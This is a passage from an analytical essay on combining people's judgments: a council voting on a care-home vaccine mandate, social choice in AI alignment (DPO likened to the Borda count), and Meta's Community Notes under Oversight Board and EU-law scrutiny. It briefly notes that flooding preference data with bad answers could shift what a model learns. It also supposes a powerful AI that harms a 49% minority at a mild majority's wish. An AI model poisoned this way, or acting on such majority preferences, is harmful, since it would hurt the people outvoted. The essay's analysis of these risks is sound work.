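The city could instead use different targets for the two parts. Forecasters with good records would estimate how many deaths the mandate would prevent each year, and councillors would say how many it must prevent to be justified. Suppose the estimate is 30, and the five councillors answer 5, 10, 20, 50 and "no number is enough". The median is 20, so the city adopts the mandate. If the estimate were 15, the city would not adopt it. The councillor who said 50 couldn't change the result by pretending to be completely opposed.

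This seems the best of the three for mixed questions, but it can overrule the majority. Suppose the councillor who answered 20 thinks the mandate would prevent only 10 deaths. That councillor and the two who set higher standards would vote against it, so an ordinary vote would reject it by three to two. Like the judges, the council has to choose whether to combine members' views on the premises or their votes on the conclusion, and it should choose before anyone knows which side will benefit.

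### Who decides which part is factual?

Somebody has to decide how to count deaths, even though the number looks like a factual matter. Preventing the death of a 95-year-old with a few weeks to live may count for less than preventing that of a 40-year-old. The mandate might also lead some staff to resign, which would leave residents with worse care. If the city asks its forecasters only about deaths, it has already decided that these other effects don't matter.

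People also have an interest in whether a question is classed as one of fact or of values. They have a reason to call it a question of values if they expect to lose on the evidence, or a question of fact if they expect to lose the vote.

The city could ask both sides to agree in advance which records would settle a question. If they agree, the question goes to the forecasters, and if not, everyone votes. This would work for the number of deaths among residents in a year, but probably not for whether a side effect is "serious". A stubborn group could still refuse every test. Estlund would say that some refusals are unreasonable and don't count, but somebody has to decide which ones, and the losing side may not accept that person's judgment.

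### The case for social choice in AI alignment

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train models on human feedback already combine people's preferences, often without choosing a rule for doing so. A common method treats everyone's comparisons as noisy reports of a single correct preference. When people disagree because their values differ, the method still combines their comparisons, but in a way that is hard to see.

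One widely used training method, Direct Preference Optimization, resembles the Borda count. According to Stanford, it favours answers that would win the most comparisons against randomly chosen alternatives, at least under idealised conditions. Training may therefore have the problem shown in the Borda table, where B beat A because C was on the list, even though three of the five voters preferred A to B. Adding many bad answers of one kind to the comparisons could change which good answer the model learns to give.

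Conitzer and colleagues suggest making the voting rule explicit. Several people could rank the same answers, and developers could combine the rankings using a rule chosen in advance, then train the model on the result. Or a model could predict how a representative sample of people would rate each possible answer and use those predictions to simulate a vote. It could do this each time a user asked a question. Ethical principles could also take the place of voters, with each principle producing a different ranking of the answers.

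They expect this to make AI systems fairer, more accurate and easier for people to accept. The paper argues for a research programme but doesn't test these benefits. Accuracy would improve only if people had independent evidence, and wider acceptance is a guess until somebody measures it. The stronger argument is that developers can't avoid aggregation, so they should choose the rule deliberately and let others see it.

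### Whose preferences belong in the count?

Conitzer and colleagues assume that developers start with a "stakeholder population", the people an AI system will affect. Others might have to speak for small children and animals. Social choice theory can help select a representative sample of this population, but it can't determine who belongs in it. We could vote on that, but we would first need to decide who could vote. Christiano and Bajaj (2006), in *Democracy*, treat this question separately from what we can learn about democracy from social choice theory.

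Who gets a vote can decide the result. Suppose a care home is voting on a vaccine mandate. Its 100 staff oppose the mandate by 70 to 30, and its 80 residents support it by 65 to 15. If only staff vote, the mandate loses. If residents vote too, it wins by 95 to 85. Both counts are correct, and we can't choose between them by improving the voting rule. If everyone affected gets a vote, residents' families and local hospitals have a claim too, and we would have to decide whether someone slightly affected gets a full vote.

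Including everyone also creates problems. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers a hypothetical, extremely powerful AI that always chooses whatever a majority of humanity prefers to every alternative. If 51% of people mildly preferred to hurt the other 49%, the AI would do it. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority with such a mild preference, but nobody could resist this AI. Adding up how strongly people feel doesn't solve the problem, because under some methods a single person who cares about only one outcome could outweigh billions. The essay argues that people need meaningful influence over such an AI's goals for them personally.

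Protecting people by giving them control over their own lives can conflict with what everyone wants, as the economist Amartya Sen showed. In an example that Stanford describes, Prude and Lewd have one controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody do so. If each controls their own reading, Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to read it.

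Christiano would limit the majority's power by protecting individual rights. In the care home, that might mean residents could not force a nurse to have a vaccine, however many of them voted for it. But one of the things the city is trying to decide is whether nurses have a right to refuse.

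## Who can check and challenge the result: Meta's Community Notes and other systems

A nurse who loses the argument over a vaccine mandate can read the law, find out how each councillor voted and take the city to court. People whose ratings or opinions an aggregator combines often have none of these options. Accountability means that whoever produces a result must explain it to the people affected, and that someone can question it and impose consequences. Meta's version of Community Notes is a good test case because Meta funds an outside body, the Oversight Board, to review its moderation decisions, and asked the Board for advice about the notes.

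### Meta replaces its American fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented this as a return to free expression, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Contributors began writing and rating notes on 18 March. On 7 April, the first notes appeared and the US fact-checking programme ended (Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025)).

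When a fact-checker rated a post false, Meta could show it to fewer people, but a note doesn't affect a post's reach. Contributors can, however, add notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking. Meta started from X's open-source algorithm and, like X, infers people's viewpoints only from their past ratings. It hasn't published its own code or its threshold for displaying a note. It has told the Board that it doesn't plan to let AI programs submit notes.

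In September 2025, Meta said that contributors had written more than 15,000 notes and that it had published only 6% of them, or about 900 (Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*). A year later it reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. The 50,000 probably includes only published notes, since a Meta spokesperson has said that the programme publishes an average of 240 a day, which would add up to 50,000 in about seven months. Meta hasn't given a new publication rate since September 2025, and outsiders can't calculate one without the number of notes proposed.

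It is also hard to say whether 50,000 is a lot. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares it with the 49.34 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the EU in 2025. This exaggerates the difference, because software copied each fact-check to matching posts, and a single note can now also cover several near-identical posts if contributors agree. An Indicator study offers a more informative comparison, on the same posts. It found that only 3% of the Instagram posts debunked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP also had a note (cited in Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, 2026).

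In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) examined 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter concerned US politics, and some corrected politicians. But many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

### What the Board could not see

In November 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it took Community Notes abroad, and how to weigh the reasons for leaving a country out against one another. It didn't ask whether notes worked better than fact-checks. The Board published its answer, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, on 26 March 2026.

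The Board had little evidence about Meta's own system. Meta gave it some high-level figures in confidence, such as the number of notes written and published and the average time contributors took to reach consensus. The Board therefore relied mostly on research about X and acknowledged that it couldn't assess how well Meta's programme was working.

Meta told the Board that it planned to publish downloadable data comparable to X's, which the Board took to include every note's text, ratings and status history. By November 2026, Meta was publishing only a page of links to about 40 recent notes, and it declined to discuss its plans with Mantzarlis. Mantzarlis could collect thousands of notes only because the page exposed a data feed. The feed leaves out notes that Meta never displayed, so outsiders still can't test whether Meta is withholding good ones, a test Laprevotte ran on X.

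### How agreement can harm a minority

The Oversight Board argues that agreement is a reliable sign of accuracy only if contributors are diverse, independent and acting in good faith. Paid accounts that follow the same instructions meet none of these conditions. The Board therefore recommends that Meta initially exclude countries with a history of large disinformation networks from Community Notes.

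Even when contributors are honest, the algorithm can also look for agreement across the wrong divide. X's core model places everyone on a single scale, and Meta has given the Board no sign that its own model differs. An expert told the Board that in a country divided between liberals and conservatives, contributors might disagree mainly about memes or a football star, and the algorithm would then look for agreement across that divide instead. This seems unlikely to be common, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X's scale captured the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. But such a scale can still miss an ethnic, religious or linguistic divide.

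Suppose 100 people rate a note that makes a false claim about an ethnic minority. Ninety belong to the majority, with 45 on each side of politics, and they all rate the note 0.6 higher than their leniency and the general tendency would predict. The other ten belong to the minority, with five on each side, and rate it 0.4 lower. The average is

(90 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4)/100 = 0.5

X's formula gives the note an intercept of 0.5 × 100/108.97, or 0.46. Its position is zero because the two political sides like it equally. The note meets both of X's main conditions, even though everyone in the minority rejected it.

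Now suppose the scale reflected the ethnic divide, with the majority at +0.3 and the minority at −0.9. With the same ratings, the model would attribute much of the note's support to viewpoint. The note would have an intercept of about 0.33 and a position of about 0.77, so it would fail both conditions.

The Board's term for the shared prejudice in this danger is the "bridge" between groups that otherwise disagree. If fewer people from the minority have internet access, even fewer will be there to object. The Board has little direct evidence of this. A group of South Asian organisations sent it examples from X in India, but it admits that it doesn't know how widely they apply. The arithmetic shows that the danger is real but not how often it occurs. Experts also told the Board that an algorithm could use several scales at once, though this would help only if one of them matched the relevant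 divide.

The Board wants Meta to give more weight to harms that notes might cause than to harms they might fail to prevent. It would keep notes out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and out of repressive countries until Meta shows that it can protect contributors' identities.

### Meta's reply and its plans abroad

The Board's one formal recommendation was that Meta send it the criteria for choosing countries, with evidence of how Meta had applied them, every six months during the initial expansion. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated on 5 June 2026, Meta agreed to implement this "in part". Meta intends to tell the Board about its progress and "any criteria we consider", and to discuss the format of its reports. It did not commit to the six-month schedule or to providing evidence for each country.

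On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. People there can sign up as contributors, but the public can't see the notes, and professional fact-checking continues for now. The next day, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said they had not yet received the first report and that some of the countries had the risk factors they had warned about. The International Fact-Checking Network, whose members have an interest in keeping Meta's fact-checking programme, named Nicaragua, El Salvador, Ecuador and Venezuela.

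Starting a test is consistent with Meta's promise, since the Board recommended testing before launch. But the Board also wanted Meta to release data on the American programme before expanding, and Mündges points out that Meta hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

Meta's position on fact-checking is also inconsistent. It told the Board that notes and fact-checks were "fundamentally different". Yet according to Meta's *Community Notes*, which sets out the programme's current rules, the company will consider launching notes fully and moving away from fact-checking once it is confident that notes are working well in these countries. It has given no timeline. If notes and fact-checks do different jobs, the success of notes is a poor reason to end fact-checking. Notes on X also often cite professional fact-checkers, so cutting fact-checkers'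 funding could leave contributors with fewer good sources.

### What participants can see and challenge

To check an aggregator, someone may need to know its rule and how it used their own input. If it made a mistake, they need a way to get it corrected, and an outside body that can demand changes if the operator refuses. The table compares six systems as they normally operate.

| System | The rule | How it used a person's input | Correcting an error | Outside body |
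|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's Community Notes | Public code and data | Anyone can rerun the scoring | Post authors can request more review by contributors | EU regulators, on some matters |
| Meta's Community Notes | A general description | Contributors learn when a note they wrote or rated helpful appears | Post authors can request review by different contributors | Oversight Board, which can only advise |
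| Habermas Machine | Published research | Members don't see the predictions about them | Members criticise and rank the statements | None |
| Polis | Public code, though outsiders can't always reproduce the groups | Participants don't learn whether moderators accepted their statements | Depends on the organiser | Depends on the organiser |
| Consult | Published evaluations | Officials see the themes assigned to each response | Officials can change the themes | Parliament and the courts |
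| Metaculus | Published scoring rules | Forecasters see their own scores | Forecasters can ask staff to reconsider how a question resolved | None |

People on Meta's platforms can now appeal against a note on their post, which they couldn't do when the Board published its opinion. The note stays up while different contributors rate it, and Meta removes it if they agree that it isn't helpful.

This is an improvement, but only the person who wrote the post can use it. That excludes a contributor whose accurate note never appeared, and anyone from the minority in the example unless the note is on their own post. The new reviewers also judge whether the note is helpful rather than whether it is true. If they come from the same population as the first 100 raters, they will probably reach the same verdict. A contributor who discovers that a note is false can't withdraw their "helpful" rating, because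 Meta doesn't let people change or remove ratings.

Habermas Machine groups have more chances to object. Zaghouani's untested design would let participants challenge clauses and also ask which clauses their contribution had influenced, with a stated level of confidence in the answer. To stop anyone from flooding the process with objections, each person could challenge only three clauses per round, though people from smaller groups would get a higher limit.

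A government running a consultation could do something simpler and give each respondent a reference number to look up the themes assigned to their response. The nurse who wrote about frozen valves would then see the comment filed under "quality" and could tell officials what they had missed. Most people would never look, but those with the most specific evidence might be the most likely to.

### Does public code make X accountable?

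Meta says the community, not the company, decides which notes people write and how they rate them. X makes a similar claim. But both companies write the rule that turns ratings into a decision, and a small change to that rule can have a large effect. By Laprevotte's formula, a note whose ratings average 0.5 above what the rest of the model predicts needs 36 ratings to reach X's threshold of 0.40. If X raised the threshold to 0.45, which it could do without asking any contributor, the same note would need 81 ratings.

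X tightened its rating thresholds and later added the scorer for notes with fewer ratings. Because its code and data are public, researchers can measure what such changes do. If Meta tightened its thresholds, contributors might notice only that fewer of their notes were appearing.

Public code is most useful when an operator breaks its own rule. If X hid a note that should have appeared, anyone could rerun the scoring and prove it. But if X follows its rule and withholds an accurate note, rerunning the scoring only confirms the result. The note's author can find out exactly why it failed, but can't present evidence to anyone with the power to publish it. Publishing the code provides the explanation that accountability requires and helps people ask good questions, but nobody has to act on those questions.

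Meta has the opposite problem. The Board can question the company but has little data to check the answers against. Its advisory opinions are not binding, and Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* mentions reports that Meta has considered ending the Board's funding by 2028. The Board does have some influence. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that by December 2025, Meta had committed to implementing 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations or exploring whether it could. That figure includes recommendations Meta only agreed to explore, so it may overstate the Board's influence.

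A stronger system would have public data, advance notice of rule changes with an estimate of their effects, and independent reviewers who could remove a note after seeing evidence that it was false. Appeals against published notes might be manageable. Meta publishes about 240 notes a day, so if one post author in ten appealed, reviewers would have about 24 cases a day. Unpublished notes would be much harder to handle, because if Meta still publishes only 6% of proposed notes, it rejects or leaves undecided nearly 3,800 a day. Reviewers could check a random sample of these and publish the share that were accurate, which would at least show roughly how many accurate notes go unpublished.

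Independent reviewers would bring back some of the problems that led Meta to drop fact-checkers, whom many conservatives accuse of political bias. Limiting reviewers to clear factual errors would help, though people would still disagree about which errors were factual.

### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which the Act defines as automated systems that suggest information to users or determine how prominently it appears. An algorithm that picks notes to show under posts seems to fit this definition, though the Act doesn't mention crowdsourced notes. Article 38 requires very large platforms, including X, Facebook and Instagram, to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling users. It would make little sense to apply this requirement to a system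 that chooses the same notes for everyone, even though the system profiles the raters.

Very large platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections and fundamental rights, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data on those risks. These duties could do more than Article 27 to reveal whether notes were harming minorities. But they concern risks within the EU, so they would give little help to anyone studying Meta's notes in the United States or its tests in Latin America.

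The Act gives people a right to complain when a platform removes or restricts their content. That right probably doesn't cover a note on someone's post, because the post stays up and Meta doesn't reduce its reach. It also doesn't clearly help a contributor whose note failed to get enough support.

EU law deals with fact-checking separately, through a code on disinformation that became part of the Act's framework in July 2025. Signing the code is still voluntary, and companies choose which commitments to make, but signatories now face annual audits, and regulators use the code as a benchmark for compliance with the Act. Meta has signed for Facebook and Instagram, but said in March 2025 that it would review its fact-checking commitments in light of changes such as Community Notes (Jahangir). The European Fact-Checking Standards Network argues that notes would not be an equivalent way to reduce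 risk. Meta has not announced a launch of Community Notes in the EU, but this dispute will matter if it tries to replace fact-checkers there.

The EU's AI Act instead addresses whether people know that a machine is involved. Under Article 50, an AI system that talks to people, such as one that interviews them about their opinions, must make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that a machine wrote it. Both rules had a start date of 2 August 2026, which the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act did not change.

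The rule on published text exempts text that a person has reviewed, if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that checked an AI summary of a consultation and published it under its own name could probably use this exemption. It is less clear whether X could. Volunteers review each AI-written note before it appears, but they don't take editorial responsibility for it, and X says users decide what to publish.

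Many of the systems in the table fall outside the rules on recommender systems. A government tool that sorts responses for officials isn't an online platform, and neither is a Habermas Machine session for a small private group. Article 27 also exempts small companies, which may include the operators of some consultation and forecasting sites. The AI Act applies to more kinds of organisation, but a council could comply with Article 50 by labelling a statement as AI-generated, without telling residents which people's opinions the system had left out.
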